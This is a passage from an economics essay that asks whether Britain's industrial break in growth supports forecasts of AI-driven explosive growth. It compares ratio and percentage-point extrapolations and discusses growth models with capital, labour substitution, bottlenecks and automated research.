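The model also works much less well for output per person. When it is fitted to that series, its typical history has income per person exploding before 6600 BC. When it is fitted to population alone, the median explosion date is 2175. The long acceleration is therefore a pattern in total output and offers little direct support for expecting income per person to follow the same curve.

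### Smooth acceleration or a single change of phase

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the evidence for a smooth acceleration before industrialisation is very weak. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Ancient output is even less certain than ancient population. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death left English survivors considerably richer.

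Roodman checked how much such errors matter. Multiplying or dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller adjustments for later ones, moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. The date therefore changes little if the figures are consistently too high or too low, but the check can't show whether growth rose smoothly over the thousands of years they cover.

Garfinkel tested this by fitting Roodman's kind of equation to population from 10,000 BC onwards, adding later observations one at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was positive for most of the period, but mainly because of the single observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BC.

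He also points out that any series with one large, lasting rise in growth will produce a positive B. An economy that didn't grow at all before 1700 and then grew at 2 per cent a year would pass the test, even though its growth never accelerated smoothly. A positive B for the whole of history therefore can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or rose in a single step.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in a comment on Garfinkel's post that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. But he thinks a noisy, continuous acceleration is a simpler hypothesis than several separate modes, and notes that growth kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. Both objections are fair, and with so few reliable observations, failing to find an acceleration before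 1750 is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

Garfinkel leans towards a single change of phase around the time of the Industrial Revolution, in which some barrier to growth disappeared or a new feedback loop began. One reason is that Britain produced most of the important inventions, even though China was similarly advanced and had perhaps 30 times as many people. Another is that coal removed the limit that land had placed on energy.

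Kremer's model does not require the most populous country to lead. Because ideas spread between countries, it treats the whole connected world as one pool of inventors. Christiano adds that on a scale of 10,000 years, Britain's lead of a few centuries over China is just noise. That may be right, but the model then cannot explain why growth took off in Britain around 1800, which anyone using steam as a precedent needs to know. British records, with their late acceleration, also look more like a change of phase than like the growth the model describes.

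A third possibility is that productivity grows by fixed amounts, with occasional breaks when the amount changes. Between breaks, the growth rate slowly falls, as it does when productivity goes from 100 to 102 to 104. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that this pattern describes total factor productivity better than exponential growth does, with the amount increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern across countries, and finds that professional forecasts fit it too.

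### Why the pattern failed in the twentieth century

Kremer's feedback loop requires societies to have more people as they get richer, but in the twentieth century richer societies began to have fewer children. The world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s.

Kremer gave several possible reasons, including longer education and higher wages, which mean parents give up more income when they spend time raising children. In his full model, population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income rises past the turning point and the loop weakens. The model explains the slowdown well, but Kremer already knew about the slowdown when he built it.

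Fewer births would matter less if ideas were still as easy to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* considers models with diminishing returns to research more plausible. In these models, the population must grow exponentially to keep economic growth constant, so it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880. But population cannot be the only influence on growth. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing steadily.

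A richer economy does not automatically produce more human researchers, but it could build more computers and run more AI systems on them. If those systems could do the work of researchers, more output would again lead to more ideas, which would raise output further. This loop could also run much faster than before, because building a data centre takes less time than raising and educating a generation.

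AI could plausibly restart the old pattern of accelerating growth, but the historical data can't show that it will, because every observation comes from an economy in which people had the ideas. For the pattern to resume, AI would have to replace researchers well enough that more output again led to more ideas, and other bottlenecks would have to ease too.

### The chance of another break

If Roodman's equation describes the future as well as the past, another acceleration is almost certain this century. In his model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure is valid only if the equation is right. The main uncertainty is whether the equation still applies, since growth has been falling short of its predictions for decades.

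Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that there would still be a good chance of explosive growth this century if Garfinkel is right and history is a series of separate growth modes, because Hanson's extrapolation also leads there. He accepts that the case for explosive growth would then be somewhat weaker, since there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

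Garfinkel partly agrees. If the growth rate has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, he would put the odds of at least one more jump above 50 per cent. But his estimate has no time limit, and farming and industry were thousands of years apart, so even a likely third jump might not come this century. Philippon's breaks are closer together, with three since 1650, so another within a century or so is quite believable. But the last one left American growth at about 2 per cent a year.

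If the Industrial Revolution was a unique event, such as an escape from dependence on land, counting past jumps in growth is a poor way to predict the next one. The case that AI will cause another jump would then have to rest on what AI can do.

These readings also imply different roles for technology. AI Impacts notes that if the Industrial Revolution was a sharp departure from the trend, particular new technologies may be able to change world economic growth. If growth instead accelerated smoothly, another rise is more likely, but steam mattered less, because growth would have risen around that time anyway. Someone who argues from steam to AI therefore can't use the long trend to show that another rise is likely while also treating the steam engine as the cause of the earlier one.

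## How large a change the precedent supports

Even if growth accelerates again, the British precedent supports very different estimates of how much, depending on how people measure the earlier acceleration. If growth rose at least tenfold then, another tenfold rise would take today's 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent. If it rose by about one percentage point, another such rise would take it to about 3 per cent.

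### The tenfold argument

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes a detailed case for taking the larger figure seriously. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy and used Roodman's figures for total world output. In that series, growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Written out as premises, the argument from precedent is:

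1. Growth has risen about tenfold or more before.
2. Advanced AI could be a cause of a comparable kind.
3. What carries over from the past is the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one.
4. So nobody can dismiss growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year merely because it lies outside experience.

Davidson uses the tenfold ratio mainly to answer people who think 30 per cent growth is too far from anything yet observed to be worth discussing. He writes that the ratio does not prove such growth is possible, "far from it". Most of his case rests on growth theory and the possibility that AI could replace human workers. He gives explosive growth a probability of more than 10 per cent this century in his conclusion, and about 30 per cent in an appendix. The two are compatible because the first is a minimum. He calculates that minimum by multiplying a chance of at least 30 per cent that sufficiently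 advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of at least a third that explosive growth follows.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the same benchmark in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They describe the Industrial Revolution as an acceleration of "a factor of ten or more" and ask whether AI could cause another. They call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 per cent within a year, so a quick recovery from a disaster would not count. They estimate about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will occur this century. They also warn that such forecasts apply growth models to conditions in which the models are untested.

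The second premise is still unproven. Industry made land less important to production, and AI might do the same to labour. But *Explosive growth from substitution* points out that labour's share of income has fallen little so far in the 2020s. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland had, so it may be harder to replace.

The first premise also has a problem, at least in Davidson's version, because his tenfold steps come partly from the markers he chose. Growth that rises from 0.03 to 3 per cent has to pass 0.3 per cent, and one could equally describe the same history as a single hundredfold rise or as six or seven doublings. The figures are not evidence that growth naturally accelerates in tenfold steps.

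By Davidson's dates, economic growth took more than 6,000 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, then about 500 years to reach 3 per cent. He admits that reaching 30 per cent by 2100 would be a faster tenfold rise than any before, but replies that each earlier rise was also faster than the last.

His figures, like Roodman's, describe total output. World population is growing by only about 1 per cent a year, so for world output to grow at 30 per cent, output per person would have to grow at nearly 30 per cent. It has never grown at anything like that rate for long in any large economy. The British figures for income per person are therefore the better guide to what the precedent implies for living standards.

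### Multiplying and adding

On Clancy's figures, the growth rate of British income per person rose about 15-fold, or by 0.95 percentage points. The next table applies both the multiple and the percentage-point increase to a modern economy growing at 2 per cent. It does the same with two comparisons from the Crafts and Mills estimates, one starting in the Middle Ages and the other in the eighteenth century.

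| Estimate of the British break | Ratio | 2% multiplied by the ratio | 2% plus the added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy, 0.07% to 1.02% | 15 | 30% | 2.95% |
| Crafts and Mills, medieval start, 0.03% to 1.03% | 34 | 68% | 3.0% |
| Crafts and Mills, eighteenth-century start, 0.27% to 1.03% | 4 | 8% | 2.8% |

Multiplying by the ratio of the growth rates gives anything from 8 to 68 per cent, while adding the difference between them gives about 3 per cent every time. The range from multiplying should be wider still, because the confidence interval for medieval growth in the Crafts and Mills estimates extends down to zero, where the ratio is undefined.

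The gap between these forecasts is easy to underestimate. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make them ten times as rich in that time and a hundred times as rich in 30 years.

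After 15 years, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be 56 per cent richer, compared with 35 per cent at today's rate. At 30 per cent it would be 51 times as rich, and at 68 per cent about 2,400 times. Nobody argues for growth of 68 per cent, but the rule that gives 30 per cent also gives 68 per cent with a slightly different guess about medieval England.

Adding the precedent's increase in growth to America's 2 per cent can give somewhat more or less than 3 per cent, depending on what counts as the precedent. The whole rise from almost no growth to 2 per cent would suggest about 4 per cent. Steam's own contribution, which was about 0.4 points a year at its peak, would suggest 2.4 per cent.

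### Measuring the break against ordinary variation

In his July 2026 post, Clancy proposes a third way to extrapolate from the break. He starts from a common exchange. One person says that growth above 20 per cent a year is too far outside experience to believe. Another replies that people in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as hard to believe, and would have been wrong.

Clancy thinks the two cases differ. Before industrialisation, a good harvest could noticeably raise national income in a single year, and a bad one could cut it. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, ten times the average growth rate was only 0.7 per cent, so single years of growth that fast were fairly common. Today ten times the average is around 20 per cent, and years like that are much rarer.

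Suppose, as an invented example, that annual growth in both periods followed a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average) of 3 percentage points. With an average of 0.07 per cent, growth would exceed 0.7 per cent in about 42 years out of every 100. With an average of 2 per cent, it would exceed 20 per cent about once in a billion years. Real economies have more extreme years than a bell curve allows, but not nearly enough to make the two outcomes similarly likely.

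The post then measures the size of the British break in standard deviations and applies a break of the same size to modern economies:

new growth rate = current rate + (rise in Britain's rate ÷ standard deviation then) × standard deviation now

This method gives the same answer as adding the percentage points if growth varies as much today as it did then, and adds half as many points if growth varies half as much. Clancy's result for frontier economies is growth of about 2.8 per cent a year, which is clearly faster than today but far short of a tenfold acceleration. After 50 years, it would leave people almost 50 per cent richer than growth of 2 per cent would.

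A good answer to the point about incredulity is that someone in 1700 would not have found it odd for income to grow by 1 per cent in a year. They would have found it strange that such growth could continue for a century, but even sustained growth had a near precedent. On the Crafts and Mills figures, trend growth was 0.84 per cent a year from 1663 to 1707. By contrast, no frontier economy has grown by nearly 20 per cent a year for even one decade.

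The method is harder to justify as a measure of how large a break to expect. Harvests caused much of the old variation, and a good harvest differs from a lasting improvement in technology. Farming's share of the economy has since shrunk, which probably made growth steadier, but it is unclear why that should make a new technology add less to the trend. Errors in the early figures could also make medieval income look more erratic than it was. Britain's break would then seem smaller in standard deviations, and the forecast of 2.8 per cent would be too low.

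### Jones's objections and Davidson's replies

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, accepted that growth had accelerated greatly, citing Pritchett's argument about the subsistence floor. But he rejected the inference from that acceleration to growth of 30 per cent a year, which he thought very unlikely.

Jones's first objection is that the ratio depends on a starting rate that nobody knows. If growth rose to 3 per cent from 0.03 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent, it rose a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning we should take growth of 300 per cent seriously. The rise in percentage points is nearly the same from either starting rate. Jones therefore thinks history has shown that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, and says that nothing like a 30-point rise has ever happened.

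Jones's rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent is in the growth rate of total world output, although he goes on to discuss income per person. Adding 2.7 points to world output growth of about 3 per cent would bring it to just under 6 per cent. Growth in income per person at the frontier has risen by about 2 points since the Middle Ages, and the British part of that rise was about 1 point.

Jones also calculated that if growth of 30 per cent a year lasted for 25 years, people would become 1,000 times richer. He rounded the doubling time to 2.5 years; without rounding, the figure is about 700. American income per person today is roughly 100 times what people need to survive, so 25 years of such growth would multiply income by about seven times as much as all of history has.

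Davidson replied that much early technological progress went into feeding more people instead of making each person richer, so income understates how far technology has come. He preferred to say that ten years of 30 per cent growth would bring as much progress as the last hundred years. That is roughly right, since ten years at 30 per cent multiplies income by 14, which would take about 130 years at 2 per cent.

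Jones accepted that he might have overstated the comparison with all of history. He said the plausibility of 30 per cent growth depends on how long it lasts, because a century of it would multiply income by 250 billion. He found a limited period, such as a decade, "more plausible". Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last.

Davidson conceded that the ratio's sensitivity made him less inclined to rely on it, but he still found it somewhat persuasive for two reasons. One was an imagined conversation in 1600. An economist observes that growth has already gone from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, so it could rise tenfold again, to 3 per cent. A colleague rejects this, wrongly as it turned out, because growth has only risen by about 0.3 percentage points and an economy growing at 3 per cent would double every 25 years, which seems absurd.

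Davidson's example is a fair warning against treating the past range of growth as a limit, but a much weaker reason to prefer ratios. Davidson chose 1600 knowing what came next. If an economist had made the tenfold argument in 1900, the increase would still not have happened, and if one had made it in 1400, it would have taken about 500 years. The example also uses total output. For British income per person, the colleague would have had to rule out growth of 1 per cent, which would have seemed much less absurd.

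Davidson's other reason was that one can avoid absurd ratios by counting an early growth rate only if it lasted for several doublings of output, which rules out starting rates arbitrarily close to zero. The rule may work for world output, since population growth allowed output to double many times before 1700. But it would exclude the British figures, because at 0.07 per cent a year income takes almost a thousand years to double even once. So the rule may support the tenfold ratio for total output, but not the fifteenfold ratio for income per person.

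The choice between ratios and differences also affects formal forecasts. In an appendix, Davidson builds a simple model of world output that starts from today's growth rate. Each time output has grown by 60 per cent, the model multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from past ones, with recent ratios more likely to be drawn. In his preferred version, there is an even chance of explosive growth by 2093. He says in a footnote that explosive growth would have come much later if he had measured past changes as differences.

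Suppose growth once rose from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and every later change is the same size. If "the same size" means multiplying by 1.5, growth of 3 per cent takes six changes to reach 30 per cent. If it means adding half a point, it takes 54. Davidson chose ratios because Roodman's model uses them, so the early date follows partly from an assumption, not tested against the data, about how growth changes.

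A ratio would be right in some circumstances. If progress depends on how much research people do, and AI multiplies that research by ten, technology might improve ten times as fast, at least for a while. But if AI is one more source of productivity gains, its contribution adds to the others, as steam's did in Crafts's growth accounts. We cannot tell from the British record which case AI will resemble.

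Jones also objected that economies could not adjust so quickly. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would mean replacing most equipment again and again, and the owners and workers who stood to lose, such as airlines and pilots, would try to prevent it. He also expected bottlenecks in whatever AI could not do well. The history of steam gives some support to his point about adjustment, since even mill owners with no political reason to resist often kept their water wheels. However, other cases provide better evidence than Victorian Britain of how fast a whole economy can rebuild itself.

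### The fastest growth on record

China's GDP grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018, according to figures Davidson cites. Growth at that rate for 40 years multiplies output by about 38. China's population also grew, so output per person rose more slowly, at roughly 8.5 per cent a year. Japan's economy grew at about 9 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and South Korea's grew about as fast for roughly three decades from the mid-1960s. No large economy has sustained growth of much more than 10 per cent a year.

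Davidson argues that growth of 30 per cent a year would be only three times as fast as China's 10 per cent, though he admits that China's was catch-up growth. Because growth compounds, the difference in output would eventually be much more than threefold. Twenty years at 10 per cent multiplies output by about 7, while twenty years at 30 per cent multiplies it by about 190.

*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) makes a similar comparison, likening the AI company Anthropic's "extreme" scenario of 15.4 per cent annual growth to China's quarter-century of rapid development. The comparison understates how extreme the scenario is. Over 25 years, 15.4 per cent growth would multiply output by 36, compared with about 10 at China's average rate.

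The larger difficulty is that China, Japan and South Korea were catching up with richer countries. They could import machines, copy production methods and send students abroad. A frontier economy has no such stock of ready-made technology to draw on. Growth in Japan and South Korea slowed sharply as their incomes approached those of the richest countries, which is what we would expect if most of that growth came from catching up.

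Still, the Asian cases help to answer Jones's objection about adjustment. They show that a country can build cities, factories and railways, and move hundreds of millions of people into new kinds of work, while growing at 9 or 10 per cent a year for decades. Slow construction and retraining therefore don't hold an economy to 2 or 3 per cent. If AI produced useful designs much faster than firms could adopt them, a frontier economy might have a large backlog of technology to put into use, as a catching-up economy does. China's record would then be a more relevant precedent than Britain's, but it would suggest growth of perhaps 10 per cent, and only while the backlog lasted.

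The world could also grow quickly by catching up, without any acceleration at the frontier. Davidson noted that some people already consume more than 1 million dollars' worth of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is about 10,000 dollars. If AI allowed everyone to consume that much, output would rise a hundredfold without requiring new kinds of goods. At 30 per cent growth a year, this would take 18 years.

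Jones replied that this was a very different argument. Poor countries have long had access to better technology, and economists usually explain their failure to adopt it by corruption, insecure property rights, conflict and other government failings, which AI would not obviously fix. Davidson answered that a shortage of skilled labour also contributes, since highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn good salaries there, and that AI could supply such skills. He may be right, but the ordinary kind of catching up would not sustain explosive growth for long. In Davidson's figures, American output per person is about six times the world average. Growing at 30 per cent a year, the rest of the world would close a gap of that size in about seven years.

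### What a single break can show

The precedent provides only one growth rate before the break and one after it, so different rules for the size of the change fit equally well. The rise from 0.07 per cent to 1.02 per cent can be described as multiplying the growth rate by about 15 or as adding 0.95 percentage points. Choosing between these rules on historical evidence would require a second break.

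The later step from Britain's 1 per cent growth to America's 2 per cent is the nearest thing to a test of whether growth rises by the same ratio each time or by the same number of percentage points. Someone in 1880 who expected the British ratio to repeat would have forecast growth of about 15 per cent. Someone who expected the same rise in percentage points would have forecast 2 per cent, which matches the growth of America, the new frontier country. The test is imperfect, because it compares two countries and some of America's early growth was catching up, but the second forecast was still much more accurate.

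The decades after 1870 give another reason to doubt the ratio. In *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to a prediction that AI would raise American growth above 20 per cent within ten years. He wrote that electricity, consumer goods and fast travel had created an entirely different world in about fifty years, yet he knew of no extreme growth or productivity figures from the period. A technology can change how nearly everyone lives without pushing growth far outside the normal range, so people who expect AI to be that important need not expect 20 per cent growth.

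Some evidence does favour measuring the change as a ratio rather than in added percentage points. In Brad DeLong's figures for the world's technology, growth rises from 0.2 to 0.6 to 2 per cent a year. Each rate is about three times the previous one, whereas the increase grows from 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. If the rate tripled again, it would reach about 6 per cent. That would be an extraordinary change, but it is well short of 20 or 30 per cent, and it rests on estimates that DeLong himself treats as approximate.

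The best-supported way to apply Britain's rise in growth to AI is to add the same number of percentage points to today's growth rate. The result hardly depends on the medieval growth rate, which is unknowable, and this method did much better on the one later case available. Clancy's method gives nearly the same answer, but it also assumes that harvest-driven swings are a sensible unit for measuring changes in technology.

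The precedent supports a lasting rise in frontier growth to about 3 per cent, or about 4 per cent if it includes the American step. Moll and Imas expect AI to become far more capable. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline and growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely.

But one break in the growth trend does not set an upper limit on later ones. Anyone in 1850 who took Britain's 1 per cent as the most that industry could deliver would have been wrong by half about America, and by far more about China. Nor can we infer from one break how probable another is. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that history gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than people often suppose, but it does not show that there won't be one. Davidson can reasonably say that 30 per cent growth is not impossible, but Britain's experience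 does not show that it is likely, and he does not argue that it does.

If the smaller figure is right, a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would be hard to notice. The Bennett School article credits broadband with adding about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, as much as industrialisation added in Britain, but that surge ended within a decade. If yearly growth varies around its trend by about 2 points, which is roughly normal for a rich country, it would take about 16 years of data before a rise from 2 to 3 per cent clearly stood out from chance, whereas a rise to 30 per cent would be obvious in the first year.

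## What growth theory says about AI and steam

Adding Britain's one percentage point to today's growth rate makes sense if AI changes the economy in roughly the way steam did. In economists' models, AI could raise growth by much more in two ways. It could replace human labour in nearly all production, so that a shortage of workers no longer limits output. It could also take over research and make technology improve faster. Steam did neither, because people still had to tend the machines in mills and design better engines.

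### Capital's share and long-run growth

The usual starting point is the growth model Robert Solow published in 1956. In it, people invest a fixed fraction of output in new equipment while technology improves at a steady rate. Capital per worker and output per worker eventually grow at the same rate, g. Putting that into the growth accounting equation gives g = α × g + growth in TFP, or

long-run growth in output per worker = growth in TFP ÷ (1 − α)

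where α is capital's share of national income. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the gain in equipment, and the equipment raises output again. The larger capital's share, the more each round of investment adds.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put total factor productivity (TFP) growth in American private business at 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. Long-run growth per worker equals TFP growth divided by one minus capital's share of income. If capital's share is 0.4, growth per worker is 1.2 ÷ 0.6, or 2 per cent a year, which is about the actual American rate. If automation raised capital's share to 0.9, the same TFP growth would give 1.2 ÷ 0.1, or 12 per cent. Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is coming soon, but they agree that nothing in standard theory rules it out.

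But the formula gives only the long-run growth rate. Suppose capital's share jumped overnight from 0.4 to 0.9 in an economy with a constant population that invests a fifth of its output and loses 5 per cent of its equipment to wear each year. Growth would rise from 2 to 3 per cent immediately, but would reach only about 3.6 per cent after ten years and 5 per cent after thirty, because capital takes a long time to build up. If the economy also doubled its investment to two-fifths of output, growth would jump to about 9 per cent immediately. An automated economy's early growth would therefore depend heavily on how much it invested.

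### When investment can buy workers

In an ordinary economy, investment adds machines but not people, so each extra machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less to output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can do every job as well as a person. Investment can then add AI workers as well as machines, and doubling both doubles output. Labour no longer limits growth, so the economy can grow quickly even if technology stops improving.

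How quickly depends on the cost of an AI worker. In their model, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the fraction of output that people invest. They estimated the cost at about $15,000, from hardware prices in 2023 and a guess that the human brain performs around 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, people would need to invest about 20 per cent of output, which is normal for a Western country.

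This calculation is rather generous. It treats wear on equipment as negligible, but the cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years. If a third of the AI workforce wore out every year, the investment needed would rise to about 35 per cent of output. If wear were negligible but each AI worker cost $30,000, the investment needed would be about 32 per cent. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, so neither change rules out explosive growth. The requirement that AI can replace people in every job, including physical ones, is much harder to meet.

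Full automation would also affect wages very differently from steam. British wages could rise during industrialisation because the new machines still needed workers. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within twenty years. Growth rises to about 18 per cent a year, but wages fall by about 85 per cent, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

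### Land then, labour now

According to an argument published in 2026, AI could free economies from their dependence on labour, much as steam freed Britain from its shortage of land.

A version of Solow's formula that includes land suggests how much steam could have gained this way:

long-run growth in output per worker = (growth in TFP − land's share × population growth) ÷ (1 − capital's share)

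Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's share fell from 0.54 to 0.29. With the British population growing at about 1.1 per cent a year, that fall would have cut the drag of population growth from about 0.6 percentage points a year to 0.3. That is a useful gain by the standards of the time, but even if land had stopped mattering altogether, the gain would have been only about twice as large, because Britain still needed workers.

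AI that replaced labour could raise growth far more than steam did, because most national income goes to labour and investment could supply everything else production needs except natural resources. In this respect, the steam analogy understates AI's potential.

AI would free the economy from labour only if it accounted for most of the value the economy produces and its supply chain needed few people. That chain includes chip factories, power stations and data centre construction. If each of these still depended on human workers, labour would limit AI itself. Nobody seems to have measured carefully how much labour the whole chain uses or whether the amount is falling.

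Labour's share of income has still fallen little, even though automation has continued. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in American business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. Machines made the tasks they took over cheaper, so businesses spent less on each one. Labour's steady share suggests that people are still the scarce input, which is what matters for the comparison with land.

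### Why cheap things stop mattering

The economist William Baumol pointed out that when productivity rises in some industries but not others, the products of the industries that have not improved become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending. Those industries then increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

Benjamin Jones, the economist who reviewed Davidson's report, gives the example of a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine in 2018. Farming has become so productive, and corn so cheap, that further improvement hardly affects GDP. Agriculture's share of American output has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent. Jones also doubts that more machines would help much with some things people want. A self-driving car, for instance, replaces the driver but does not make the trip any faster,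 and doubling the number of cars in a city might slow traffic.

Suppose an economy consists of two equally important tasks. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can stand in for the other: it is the percentage by which people change the mix when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, and the tasks produce a and b, then

total output = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

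Both tasks start at 1. AI then does more and more of one, while people keep doing the other at the old rate.

| Output of the automated task | Total output | Automated task's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

Even an unlimited supply of the automated task only doubles total output. Most of the gain comes early, and the task's share of the economy then falls almost to zero, as corn's did. The doubling adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth if it takes ten years, or about 2.3 if it takes thirty. The boost then ends, so automating the task raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

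The example counts against both extreme views. In it, a bottleneck in half of the economy prevents lasting explosive growth, but an economy already growing at 2 per cent would grow at about 9 per cent for a decade, far above the steam benchmark. Davidson similarly suggested, in reply to Benjamin Jones, that AI experts in law, medicine, teaching and business could greatly increase output before such services became too cheap to matter, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs in the meantime.

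Steady automation does not necessarily accelerate growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) describe an economy in which growth stays constant and capital's share of income remains well below 100 per cent, even though machines eventually do nearly everything. Each newly automated task raises capital's share, while the falling cost of older automated tasks lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out.

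### How strong the weak links are

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They give a general formula for what happens when part of the economy becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If that part earns a share s of income and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The next table applies it to different parts of the economy. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. Work that someone could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of GDP, if it earns half of all labour income.

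| Part made unlimited | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, 33% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| Half the economy | 1.35 | 2.00 | 8 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The elasticity matters a great deal once AI can do a large part of the work. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite Alwyn Young's estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. These figures come from ordinary changes in the mix of people and machines, so they may be a poor guide to an economy where cognitive work is almost free and firms have strong reason to redesign production around it.

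Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses its own model and finds a much larger effect. Growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30 per cent requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of them. The model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. With that elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's formula, making 30 per cent of the economy unlimited would raise output by 73 per cent, compared with 17 per cent at their own elasticity. Spread over five years, the larger gain would add about 12 percentage points a year to growth and the smaller one about 3. Epoch AI's model also includes reinvestment of the gains, which raises growth further.

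Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. They also find that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but existing machines had still improved, later TFP growth would have been 87 per cent lower. Similarly, steam's contribution to growth peaked only after engines had spread from mines and mills to railways.

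These estimates depend on ChatGPT's answers about which of about 150 tasks machines had taken over in each year. If automation was half as fast as those answers imply, the measured lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The timing of the forecasts depends partly on this measurement, but the importance of weak links does not.

In their simulations of the future, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business generally, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If every machine improved as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth would exceed 6 per cent by 2030 and approach 10 per cent by 2040. Income would then become infinite before 2060, unless people always had to do some of the tasks. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2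 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so it may exaggerate how soon growth accelerates.

In the model, whether people must always do a few of the tasks makes little difference to growth for decades, but it determines growth in the long run. Growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. If people always have to do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at them. That would be slower than today, though in a far richer economy.

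Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between the two groups. The groups also disagree about when AI will be able to do the work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, largely because its author expects automation much earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. So people who agree on the elasticity could still give very different forecasts.

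### Automating research

Bottlenecks limit the gains from cheaper production, but better research might remove them. In Benjamin Jones's example, a faster vehicle would help the passenger, but someone has to invent it first. Crafts likewise attributes Britain's lasting growth to a new "method of invention".

A common model of research is

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^φ

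The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. For the growth rate to stay constant, research effort has to keep rising:

long-run growth of technology = (λ ÷ φ) × growth of research effort

On the evidence that Erdil and Besiroglu use, λ ÷ φ is about a third. If research effort grew at 4 per cent a year, technology would then improve by about 1.3 per cent a year, close to the American figure.

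Suppose a one-time advance in AI makes research permanently ten times as productive. If λ is 1, technology at first improves ten times as fast. But the easier ideas soon run out, and after ten years technology is improving less than three times as fast as it did before the advance. Progress eventually returns to its old rate, but the level effect is very large, leaving technology a little over twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

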